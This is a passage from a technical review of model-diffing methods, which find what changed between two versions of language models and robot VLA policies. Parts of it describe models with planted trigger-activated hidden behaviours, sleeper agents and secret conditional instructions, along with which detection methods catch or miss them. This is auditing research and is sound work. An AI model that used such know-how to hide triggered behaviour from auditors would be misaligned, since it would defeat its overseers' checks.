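Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group in each context. In a model that had learned false facts about both baking and code comments, one group contained baking terms and another mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents and had nothing to do with the planted facts.

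### Teaching a model to describe its own change

These methods run text through both versions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to describe the weight difference more directly. They train an adapter, a small low-rank addition to the weights, that is meant to let a fine-tuned model answer a question about how it has changed.

Training the adapter requires many fine-tuned versions of the same starting model, each with a known change. If Mᵢ is one of these versions, yᵢ the correct description of its change, q the question and A the adapter, training minimizes

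loss = average over i of error(yᵢ given q, from Mᵢ + A)

Goel and colleagues created 4,760 versions. Each one refers to a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message begins with a certain code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100 by asking what topic the model had been trained on. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

For a Qwen model with four billion weights, the adapter's average grade was 4.76. Asking the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Neither comparison method used the code, so the topic rarely came up. The adapter revealed the topic without the code, and still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible space, which had not occurred in its training. This is strong evidence that a changed model contains a readable description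 of a change that does not show in its ordinary answers. It is not yet known whether the adapter reads the weights or the activations that result from them.

The method works only for the kind of change the adapter was trained to describe. A second adapter, trained on 8,760 versions that had learned news stories, scored 4.22 for summarizing the news in unseen versions. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the same task, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as having no adapter. Using the method therefore requires knowing roughly what kind of change to expect and producing thousands of examples of it. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training data will help.

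The adapter also couldn't learn to report when the hidden behavior occurs. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, and the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five language models. The researchers suspect that this task is inherently harder. A model may only need to activate part of the hidden behavior to name its topic, but to name the code it would have to work backwards through whatever computation recognizes the code. Learning that a new version of a robot's policy sometimes grips harder might likewise be easier than learning which objects trigger the change.

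### One dictionary for two versions

Sparse autoencoders can be used without knowing beforehand what kind of change to look for. But fitting a separate one to each version is unreliable, because two autoencoders can give different results even for the same network, as Ahmed and colleagues found with OpenVLA.

One solution is to start both from the same dictionary of features. Minder and colleagues describe a method of this type by Bricken and colleagues (2024), called stage-wise model diffing. It fits a sparse autoencoder to the old version, continues to train it on the new version and tracks how the features change. A simple measure for feature i is

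change = 1 − cosine similarity of (old direction, new direction)

One way to compare two versions of a language model is to take an autoencoder trained on the old version, continue training it on the new one, and score how much each feature's direction changes. A feature that kept its direction scores 0. Researchers have used this method on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only after a trigger. Some features could shift simply because the autoencoder was trained for longer, so a sensible control would be to continue training a copy of it on the old version.

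A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns both sets of directions at once:

old activations ≈ b + Σ αᵢ × uᵢ

new activations ≈ b′ + Σ αᵢ × uᵢ′

Feature i has the same strength αᵢ in both versions, but a separate direction in each. If uᵢ has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the old version and seems to exist only in the new one. Researchers measure this with the ratio

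Rᵢ = |uᵢ′| / (|uᵢ| + |uᵢ′|)

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally large in both versions, and a value of 1 means only the new version has it.

The original crosscoders often got this wrong. To keep the number of active features low, their training adds a penalty of λ × αᵢ × (|uᵢ| + |uᵢ′|) for each feature. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and accounts for 0.1 of the old version's activations and 0.3 of the new version's. The crosscoder then chooses the lengths u and u′ that minimize

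(0.1 − u)² + λu + (0.3 − u′)² + λu′

With λ = 0.2, the best choice is u = 0 and u′ = 0.2. This gives R = 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the new version, although the old version has it at a third of the new version's strength. Without the penalty, R would be 0.75.

The penalty also doesn't prevent the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. The penalty is 2λ for a single feature with length 1 in both versions, and it is also λ + λ = 2λ for two features that are active together, one for each version. Someone looking at the split features would conclude that training had removed one feature and added another.

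A crosscoder fitted to Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training produced thousands of features that seemed new, but most were present in both versions at different strengths.

Latent scaling exposes such cases. For each feature, it finds the factor β by which the feature best fits the activations h of one version:

β = the value that minimizes Σ |β × αᵢ(x) × uᵢ′ − h(x)|²

The sum runs over many inputs x. The ratio of the old version's β to the new version's β is near 0 for a feature that is truly new and near 1 for a shared one. In the example, β is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 for the old version and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for the new one. The ratio is 0.33, so the feature is not new.

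A rule called BatchTopK drops the penalty that causes the false discoveries. It keeps only the strongest features, up to a fixed average number per input, and sets the others to zero. Features are no longer penalized for contributing slightly to the old version, and splitting a feature in two uses up two places instead of one. On Gemma 2 2B, the false discoveries disappeared and the remaining features were easier to interpret. One responded when a user made a false claim.

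Crosscoders still favor shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for two versions at once. Fitting an ordinary sparse autoencoder to the activation differences avoids this. Researchers compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B by adding the differences each had captured to the old version's activations and running the result through the rest of the new version. The part of the difference that the crosscoder captured brought the outputs about 60% of the way to the new version's own, but so did the part it missed. For the autoencoder fitted to differences, the captured part brought them 88% of the way and the missed part 30%.

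Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, try to correct the bias toward shared features by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, with features that can't be used to reconstruct the other. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one. It usually also produced more false positives, which they consider an acceptable trade-off in a safety audit.

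Because the reserved share of the dictionary is fixed in advance, the crosscoder would fill it even for two identical models. A feature's presence there is therefore only a reason to test it. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that the method can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, as is the case with consecutive versions.

### Comparing only the answers

A language model can also compare what the two versions write, without using their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) send 1,000 real user prompts to both versions. A language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar notes, and a language model summarizes each group as a claim such as "the new version gives shorter answers".

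They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. It passes the answers to a third language model, the reader, and looks for features in the reader that are active more often for one version's answers than for the other's. Each claim then had to prove itself on 500 new prompts, with a language model as the judge:

frequency = share of prompts on which the behavior appears

accuracy = share of those on which the claim names the right version

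The two methods did about equally well on both measures. Asking a language model tended to produce more abstract claims, and more of them held up on the prompts they came from. The autoencoder was attached to the reader, so neither method had access to the models under comparison, and these results are not evidence against looking inside them.

Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on two planted changes. The first was training a Qwen model on risky financial advice, and both methods detected that the model recommended harmful actions. That claim was right every time the behavior appeared, but the behavior appeared on only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the direct comparison by a language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens.

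The other change was that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and instead detected a side effect of the training, which was that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. Kempf and colleagues found that none of the answers expressed the assumption, and that few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to express it.

In 2026, Google DeepMind addressed the problem of unsuitable prompts with what it calls diffing agents. Each agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, studies the answers and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. When the two models were identical, it rarely reported a difference.

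To create tests with a known answer, the researchers gave one of two copies of a model a secret instruction that applied only under certain conditions, such as to reply in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. An agent could earn half a point for identifying the behavior and half for identifying the condition. In the French example, the agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters, which earned the full point. The agents were generally better at identifying the behavior than the condition, as Goel and colleagues found with their adapters, though Google DeepMind cautions that this may depend on the behaviors and conditions it chose.

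Having both models helped most with subtle changes, such as answers that were 10% longer. In one case, the changed model indented code differently whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with access to both models noticed the different indentation but missed that it depended on the mention of an animal. An agent with access to only the changed model reported that the model named nearly all dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. That may have been true, but the agent couldn't tell whether it was new without the other model.

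The diffing agents also failed to discover that the Gemma model assumed its users were women. They found other real differences, including shorter answers and fewer reminders that the user was talking to an AI. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the planted model, because its side effects were more noticeable than the intended change, but anyone who needed to find that particular change would still have missed it.

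### The case for looking inside

Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about gender, but they did not test this. The most direct evidence comes from Goel and colleagues' hidden topics. When they included the code in their 20 ordinary questions, the answers revealed the topic about as well as the adapter did. Without the code, the answers revealed almost nothing, but the adapter still revealed the topic. Examining the adapter was therefore useful because the investigator didn't know what would trigger the behavior.

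The activation differences have a similar advantage, since random web text was enough to reveal a planted change. Diff Mining has the same advantage and doesn't use activations, but it needs the score of every token, and a company that sells access to a model can choose to provide only the finished answers.

The advantage may shrink as the agents that compare answers improve. Minder and colleagues' agent could ask at most 50 questions. Google DeepMind ran its agents 50 times for each pair of models, with several questions per run. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same planted change and computing budget.

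### Differences between released models

Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable version and a later preview. This is closer to an ordinary update, since nobody had planted a change for them to find. Both methods found changes in formatting that Google had not documented. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language model comparison described the increase in tables as a use of tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method described it as more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table.

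Google DeepMind's agents found similarly specific differences between generations of Gemini. When asked to compute Fibonacci numbers efficiently, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose different algorithms. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names. A standard test would probably not look for either difference. Another Gemini model selected these examples as the most interesting of nearly 50 findings per pair, and the researchers checked only some of them.

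Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", as one would expect from such training, but anyone who read a few of the model's answers would probably have noticed these words too.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different companies, which have different internal structures. They used a crosscoder to compare a Llama and a Qwen model, and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering each feature changed the corresponding opinions in its own model and had almost no effect in the other. Earlier research had led them to look for such political features, but they did not expect to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright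 grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied with the random initialization. In three runs with the same settings, the broad feature for Chinese politics appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice.

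In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the problem before the update reached the public. That would be more useful than detecting a preference for tables or the name of a hero, but they don't test the suggestion.

### Which changes are easiest to find

Comparing two versions has succeeded most clearly with narrow changes. Minder and colleagues' method recovered the topic of most planted changes but little or nothing of general chat training, and a modest amount of unrelated text weakened its results. A broad update can also contain several changes, and an investigator may stop looking after finding the most noticeable one.

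When two models share a starting point, their activations, like their weights, correspond one to one, so subtracting them makes sense. Subtracting Llama's activations from Qwen's would not. Goel and colleagues' adapters likewise apply only to versions of the model they were trained for. Diff Mining requires only that the two models have the same vocabulary.

That vocabulary also makes the results readable. Patchscope and Diff Mining return tokens, steering produces sentences, and an adapter lets the model answer a question. In each case, the model expresses an internal difference in words a person can understand, which a policy that outputs only motor commands cannot do. A readable result can still fall short of an explanation, as the word "chocolate" did.

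## What can comparing two versions of a robot policy show?

Only a few studies have compared the internals of two related robot policies, and none of them measured grip force. Most of the pairs also differ more than two consecutive versions would. These comparisons can narrow a change down to a kind of output, a range of layers or a single quantity such as distance. This is less detail than the best methods recover from language models, but it can help an engineer decide what to test next.

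### Reading weights as tokens

Some VLAs still use a language model's vocabulary to express their motor commands. Engineers pick a few rarely used tokens and train the model to output them as "action tokens", which software converts into movement. π0-FAST works this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) compared the general version of π0-FAST with one fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots.

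They read the weights of the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) × wᵢ

Each wᵢ is a value vector, a fixed list of numbers, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly the input x activates it. A value vector has the same length as the activations from which the model computes its token scores, so one can calculate, without images or a robot, which tokens each vector would favor if it acted directly on the output.

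For every token, Häon and colleagues counted how often it appeared among the value vectors' top tokens in each version, then ranked the changes with a standard test:

z = (new share − old share) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m))

Here n and m are the numbers of top-token places in the two versions, and p is the token's share of the places in both versions combined. If a token rose from 300 to 420 places, out of 30,000 in each version, z would be about 4.5, far more than chance would normally produce.

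Nearly all the largest changes were in action tokens. The general version spread its value vectors fairly evenly over these tokens, while the fine-tuned version concentrated them on fewer. The most common words in DROID's instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent. Häon and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly makes it easier for the model to produce the action tokens required for its new tasks.

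The result identifies a type of token but not a behavior. π0-FAST compresses a chunk of commands before dividing it into tokens, so one token can contain parts of the movements of several joints and the gripper. To learn how a more frequent token affects the grip, an engineer would have to decode it together with its neighbors, which amounts to replay.

The method also misses changes in when, or how strongly, a value vector is active. Suppose one vector closes the gripper, and contact with an object activates it 1.6 times as strongly after the update. The grip becomes firmer, but the vector and its list of top tokens stay the same.

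These models output only actions, but they still contain vectors associated with ordinary words. When Häon and colleagues strengthened value vectors associated with "fast" in OpenVLA, the robot's hand moved about 28% further on average than when they strengthened those associated with "slow". An engineer could look for vectors associated with "squeeze" or "firm" and compare them between versions. But the experiments covered only speed and height, so it is unknown whether such vectors affect the gripper.

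### How far each layer's activations move

In an appendix, Grant and colleagues compared the activations of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. They gave both models the same images, 50 from each of four sets of LIBERO tasks, and averaged the activations in each layer. Then they calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' averages.

| Layer | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
| 1–15 | Above 0.999 |
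| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 |

If both averages have the same length, a similarity of 0.999 means they differ by about 4% of that length, and 0.917 means about 41%. Grant and colleagues attribute the dip in layer 0 to different input embeddings. They conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the last third of the network and leaves the early and middle layers intact.

"Intact" is probably too strong a word for a layer just because its average activations have a high cosine similarity between the two versions. Suppose a layer has one activation that is always 100 and another, for contact, that rises from 1 in the first version to 4 in the second. The cosine similarity is still 0.9996. Opposite changes on different images also cancel out in the averages.

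Measurements in another model suggest that this matters. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, compared the total activations in each layer with what a single feed-forward block adds to them. The total was 100 to 1,000 times larger through the first two thirds of the network, and a little over 10 times larger near the end. A similarity score is therefore much less sensitive to a changed block in the early layers than in the late ones.

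OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT also differ by more than a routine update. OpenVLA picks action tokens one after another, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers directly. *VLA-Trace* (2026) notes that this alters the whole interface for predicting actions. The late layers changed most, which is unsurprising because they had to prepare a different kind of output.

A smaller comparison in the same appendix is a better guide to routine updates. Four OpenVLA-OFT models with the same kind of action head, each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks, had similarities of 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer and at least 0.998 in layer 16. These models are separate fine-tunes rather than consecutive versions. But if training on different tasks moves the average this little, a 12 mm shift in the gripper command may barely show up in it.

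The layers that change most also vary between models, and they aren't always the last ones. In *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the weights changed, relative to their original size, when vision-language models became VLAs. In OpenVLA's language model, layer 0 changed a lot, layers 1 to 23 stayed fairly stable and layers 24 to 31 changed again. In π0.5, layer 0 barely changed, layers 1 to 9 changed most and the later ones somewhat less. They warn that the weights that change most may not be the most important, so they test importance separately by removing weights and running the robot in simulation.

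### Following one quantity through both versions

Hackett and colleagues compared Molmo2-ER, a vision-language model, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, the vision-language-action model trained from it, to find out what happened to information about depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the image. This is a narrower question than how much the activations had changed.

For each of the 36 layers in both models, a small network was trained to reconstruct a depth map from the activations. The target depth maps were estimates from a separate model. The score is the share of pixels where the reconstructed depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the estimate.

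| Layers | Before action training | After action training |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.705 | 0.617 |
| 9–27 | 0.701 | 0.606 |
| 28–35 | 0.744 | 0.578 |
| 35 (last) | 0.752 | 0.506 |

Depth was harder to read from the VLA than from the original model in every layer. Over the last eight layers, it became easier to read from the original model but much harder to read from the VLA, where the score fell by 0.123.

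To find the cause of this fall, Hackett and colleagues deleted what three neighboring layers add to the activations, then trained a new readout for the last layer. They repeated this for every group of three neighboring layers in both models, treating attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Deleting the VLA's last three feed-forward contributions raised the final score from 0.506 to 0.584. Deleting its last three attention contributions raised the score only to 0.537, and deleting the feed-forward contributions in the original model made little difference. Action training therefore caused the late feed-forward blocks to interfere with the depth information. They trained the readout only once per condition, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one number.

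Hackett and colleagues say that the effect concerns how easily depth can be read from the last layer, not how well the policy works. The VLA's action expert reads from every layer of the backbone, and around layer 20 the two models' scores differ by only about 0.04, so the effect doesn't mean that the robot judges distances worse.

To study grip, an engineer could probe for the gripper's commanded opening instead of the depth map, or for the measured force if the policy receives it as an input. Probing every group of layers in both versions would show where the new version handles that quantity differently. Like any probe, this would miss changes in quantities the engineer didn't think to test.

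Even a large internal difference between two versions may have no effect on the commands. *FIBERTUNE* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "action fiber" for all the activations that lead to the same command. Training on demonstrations penalizes wrong commands, but it does not directly penalize changes in activations within a fiber. Activations can therefore drift within a fiber, or lose information about an object's color, without making the commands worse.

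Lin and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with an added objective that preserves visual information. They removed the part of the activations that predicts the action and estimated how many independent directions the rest varied along. The estimate was about 6 after ordinary training and 45 with the added objective. Success rates on LIBERO differed by only 1.35 percentage points (95.75% compared with 97.10%).

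Such a difference could still matter for new objects. On a real arm, the two training methods had similar success with blocks of familiar colors, with 78 and 80 successes out of 96. With a green block, which was missing from the training data, they had 15 and 20 successes out of 32. The sample is small, so this result is only suggestive.

### What does not carry over from language models

Crosscoders and similar dictionaries would be the obvious tools for finding changes that nobody suspects, but searches of preprints and the web on 4 December 2026 found no study that applied a crosscoder to two versions of a robot policy. Researchers continue to improve these tools for language models. *Delta-Crosscoder*, for example, prioritizes directions that differ between the versions, because earlier crosscoders performed poorly on narrow changes.

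Another approach would suit a robot maker that releases many versions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) pools activations from a starting model and all its later checkpoints, fits one sparse autoencoder to them and freezes it. Each feature then stands for the same direction in every checkpoint, so one can plot its strength during training. An engineer could pool activations recorded while several versions of a policy hold an object, and look for features whose strength rises with the grip force.

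After finding features that differ between the two versions, engineers would have to find out what those features mean, and an action expert has no vocabulary to translate them into. Jin and colleagues write that a meaningful outcome, such as the cup being on the shelf, appears only after many correct steps. To name a feature, an engineer has to run the robot or compare the feature with recorded facts about the scene.

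The effect of a command also depends on what the robot touches. When training raises a token's score, a language model becomes more likely to output that token regardless of what happens outside the model. But when training makes the policy command the invented gripper to close 12 mm further, the force rises by 6 N on a rigid box and doesn't change if the fingers are empty. On a sponge as stiff as the gripper's controller, the force rises by only 3 N, because the sponge takes up half of the movement. An internal difference between two versions therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in force.

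Choosing inputs for the comparison is also harder for a robot policy than for a language model. Random web text was enough to reveal a planted change in a language model, but a random sample of robot recordings may contain few moments of firm contact.

Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing in the Loop*, show how a difference can hide in missing states. They compared full-precision policies with copies whose weights they had rounded to 2 bits. A simple unit illustrates the problem:

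output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

If x₂ is zero in all the recordings, any error in w₂ goes unnoticed. Suppose x₂ is the amount by which the motor current exceeds its usual level. The full-precision policy and its rounded copy then agree on every recorded grasp. Once the rounded copy squeezes a little harder, x₂ is no longer zero and the error in w₂ affects the command.

Chen and colleagues measured how the inputs to each layer differed between demonstrations and actual use. States that the rounded policy reached through its own actions accounted for 45% of the difference in the language model and up to 83% in some layers of the action head. When the researchers included such states in choosing how to round the weights, the error on those states fell in 427 of 432 layers. Although the study examined rounding rather than training, its result is another reason to include rollouts of the new version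 in a comparison.

### What the training recipe rules out

Before examining any activations, an engineer can ask which parts of the policy the update was able to change. AgiBot's online stage trains only the action expert, but other recipes freeze different parts. Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared five of them on π0.5:

| Recipe | Vision encoder | Language model | Action expert |
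|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | Frozen | Frozen | Trained |
| Frozen language model | Trained | Frozen | Trained |
| Full fine-tuning | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Low-rank | Trained | Low-rank changes | Low-rank changes |
| Low-rank language model | Trained | Low-rank changes | Trained |

An engineer with both weight files can confirm that a frozen part of the network is identical in the two versions. Its activations during rollouts will still differ if the versions lead the robot into different situations, so comparing those activations only makes sense on the same observations.

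The choice of recipe also affects later updates. Kuramshin and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to control a simulated multi-fingered hand, then left the policy unchanged and trained a small network to choose its starting noise. With the expert-only recipe, success on the practiced positions reached 95% to 100% for every checkpoint they tried. The three recipes that changed the language model did worst. A checkpoint's success rate before this second stage did not predict how well it did afterwards. They fine-tuned the policy only once per recipe, so some of the difference between recipes may be luck.

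Freezing the language model can also ruin a policy. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze the language model in MiniVLA-OFT, a smaller VLA, and success on a set of simulated tasks fell from 13.5% to zero. Freezing the vision encoders instead raised success to 20%. The language-model result probably differs from π0.5's because π0.5 has a large action expert that can learn new movements, while MiniVLA-OFT depends more on its language layers to produce actions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kuramshin and colleagues cite *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* as finding that a frozen vision-language model sharply reduced performance. Since there is no agreed recipe for which parts to freeze, a robot maker may well change its own between updates.

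Some training methods let every part of the network change but keep its weights near their old values. According to Huang and colleagues, constraining the whole network with the same strength makes all parts change by similar amounts. Their schedule keeps the early vision layers close to their starting values and lets the later language layers change more.

*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) constrains the activations during fine-tuning rather than the weights. It uses a score from 0 to 1 to measure whether inputs with similar activations in the original backbone remain similar after fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score for text fell to 0.34 in layer 24, while with the added constraint it averaged 0.95 over all layers. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) similarly finds that ordinary fine-tuning leaves OpenVLA's attention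 spread over the image, and that constraining its visual activations keeps the attention on the relevant object.

The same new demonstrations could change the whole network or mostly its late layers, depending on the training settings. If an engineer finds that the late layers changed most, this may reflect those settings and have little to do with the grip.

### Exchanging parts between versions

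An exchange test measures which part of a policy affects the grip. The engineer takes the old policy, replaces one part with the same part from the new version and runs the hybrid on the same grasps. For the invented gripper, the four combinations of backbone and action head might give these results:

| Backbone | Action head | Commanded opening | Grip force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40 mm | 10 N |
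| New | Old | 40 mm | 10 N |
| Old | New | 38 mm | 11 N |
| New | New | 28 mm | 16 N |

Each part's share of the change depends on which part the engineer replaces first. If the engineer installs the new backbone first, the force doesn't change, as the second row shows, and the new action head then adds 6 N. If the engineer installs the new action head first, it adds 1 N, and the new backbone then adds 5 N, raising the force from 11 to 16 N.

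The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

backbone = ½ × (0 + 5) = 2.5 N

action head = ½ × (1 + 6) = 3.5 N

The shares always add up to the full 6 N, but neither describes what happens when one exchanges that part alone.

A simple mechanism would produce these numbers. Suppose the backbone outputs a signal r for how rigid an object looks. For a box, r is 0.2 with the old backbone and 1.2 with the new one. The old action head doesn't use r and always grips with 10 N. The new head grips with 10 + 5 × r newtons, which is 11 N with the old backbone and 16 N with the new one. The full 6 N increase requires both the stronger signal and the head that uses it, so it can't be attributed to either component alone.

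Averages can also make opposite cases look alike. Oh and colleagues measured success rates for their hybrid VLAs. In GR00T N1.5, the improvement needed both parts, and the Shapley shares calculated from those rates are 19.7 points for the Timestep Modules and 16.3 for the other weights. In GR00T N1.6, either part was nearly enough alone, and the shares are 4.8 and 4.6. Both splits are close to even, so an engineer needs all four measurements to tell the two cases apart.

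The number of hybrids grows quickly as the engineer divides the policy into more parts. Three parts give eight combinations, but exchanging the 36 layers of an action expert separately would give about 69 billion. Only replay is fast enough to test many hybrids.

### When the parts do not fit together

Every hybrid of the two versions combines parts that were not trained together. The new action head learned to use the new backbone's activations, but the old backbone may encode the same information differently.

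Suppose an update shifts the backbone's signal, r, from 0 to 1, and the new action head learns to subtract the shift. The old head computes a grip force of 10 + 5 × r newtons, and the new one computes 10 + 5 × (r − 1). Both complete versions grip with 10 N. The new backbone with the old head gives 15 N, and the old backbone with the new head gives 5 N. The exchange test would show two large effects even though the update left the grip unchanged.

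Rounding a policy's weights produces shifts of this kind. Chen and colleagues gave a full-precision π0.5 and its 2-bit copy the same recorded inputs, then compared the signals the action expert read from the backbone each time it planned a new chunk of actions. The rounded copy's signals differed from the original's by a nearly constant amount at all 19 points in the episode. An action head taken from another version could receive similarly shifted signals, though training might change them in less regular ways.

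The engineer can check for poor fit by looking at the hybrid's other behavior as well as its grip. If a hybrid also moves the arm strangely or fails at tasks that both complete versions can do, its grip force is weak evidence about either of them. The stored range should move with the action head, because the head learned to output numbers on that scale. With AgiBot's online updates, the two backbones are identical, so exchanging the whole action expert recreates the old or the new version. Poor fit becomes possible again if the engineer exchanges individual layers within the action expert.

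### Finding a change and undoing it

If an engineer traces the firmer grip to one part of the policy, that part may not be the best place to correct it, judging by research on language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a factual sentence so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations in one layer at a time to see how much of the answer came back. They also edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a new answer. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layers they could edit successfully.

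Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) later argued that an edit can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues used a more detailed analysis to locate the components that look up facts. Edits to those components worked more reliably when the researchers rephrased the question, and were harder to reverse by further training. Careful localization can therefore help with editing, even if causal tracing alone was a poor guide.

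In the invented gripper example, too, finding the cause of a change is different from undoing it. Putting the new backbone into the old policy does not increase its grip force, but putting the old backbone into the new policy removes 5 of the extra 6 N. Restoring the old action head removes all 6 N. Either repair produces a hybrid that nobody has tested on other tasks, and it may also undo the improvements that led the maker to release the update.

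## Can two versions be proved to grip alike?

Replay, rollouts and exchange tests show how two versions behave on inputs that someone has tried, so they leave open how the new version will grip a jar it has never encountered. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a given region, tested or not. For an old version f and a new version f′, the usual statement is

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the region

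Researchers call this ε-equivalence. For the hypothetical gripper, f and f′ would be the commanded openings, and ε could be 2 mm. An update is usually supposed to change something, so an engineer would require equivalence only for the gripper command and let the arm's commands differ. The evidence in this section comes mostly from small networks that advise pilots or recognize handwritten digits.

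### Bounding the difference

A verifier can't try every input, so it calculates with intervals. Suppose a contact signal x lies between 0 and 1, and the old version grips with 10x newtons and the new one with 16x. Bounding each version separately gives 0 to 10 N for the old and 0 to 16 N for the new, so the difference, new minus old, could be anywhere from −10 to 16 N. But a difference of −10 N would require x to be 1 for the old version and 0 for the new one, when both receive the same x. A verifier that tracks the difference directly gets 6x, which lies between 0 and 6 N.

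Bounding each version's output separately can't even show that two copies of the old version grip alike, because the bounds would allow a difference of up to 10 N. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) tested two existing verifiers on a pair of identical networks. One could not prove them equal however long it ran, and the other timed out after several hours. The paper's own tool, which tracks the differences between the two networks, proved them equal in less than a second.

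ReLU makes the difference between the versions harder to track. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let each version apply ReLU to its output. Before ReLU, the difference lies between −6 and 6. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so these bounds remain valid afterwards, but the true range is now only 0 to 6. Splitting the region at x = 0 removes the error, because both outputs are 0 below that point and the difference is 6x again above it. The verifier then has two regions to check, and in a larger network each may need many more splits.

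### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

ReluDiff goes through both networks layer by layer and bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding units. If the final bounds lie within ε, the proof is complete. Otherwise, it tests sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the range of the input that seems to affect the difference most and starts again on each half. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

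At a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, ReluDiff often has to replace an expression such as 6x with the fixed numbers −6 and 6. Later layers can then no longer cancel it against another term in x. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, use sloping bounds that still depend on the inputs, and give some hidden differences a symbol of their own so that errors can cancel later. They illustrate the gain with a network of four hidden units and a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers:

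| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and extra symbols (NeuroDiff) | −1.65 to 1.18 |

VeryDiff, which Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) present in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, describes the difference as a zonotope. This is a fixed center plus a sum of terms, each of which can vary between a negative and a positive limit. If a layer has old weights W and new weights W′, the difference after it is

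W′ × (difference so far) + (W′ − W) × (old activations)

plus any change in the layer's constants. Both versions receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero. With W = 10, W′ = 16 and x between 0 and 1, the formula gives 0 to 6 again. The weight difference, which is so hard to read on its own, enters this calculation directly, and a smaller one usually gives tighter bounds.

### What the tools proved

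All three tools were tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The largest digit network has four hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 4 million weights.

| Tool | How the second network was made | Test | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
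| ReluDiff | Weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | Aircraft, ε = 0.05 | 123 of 142 | – |
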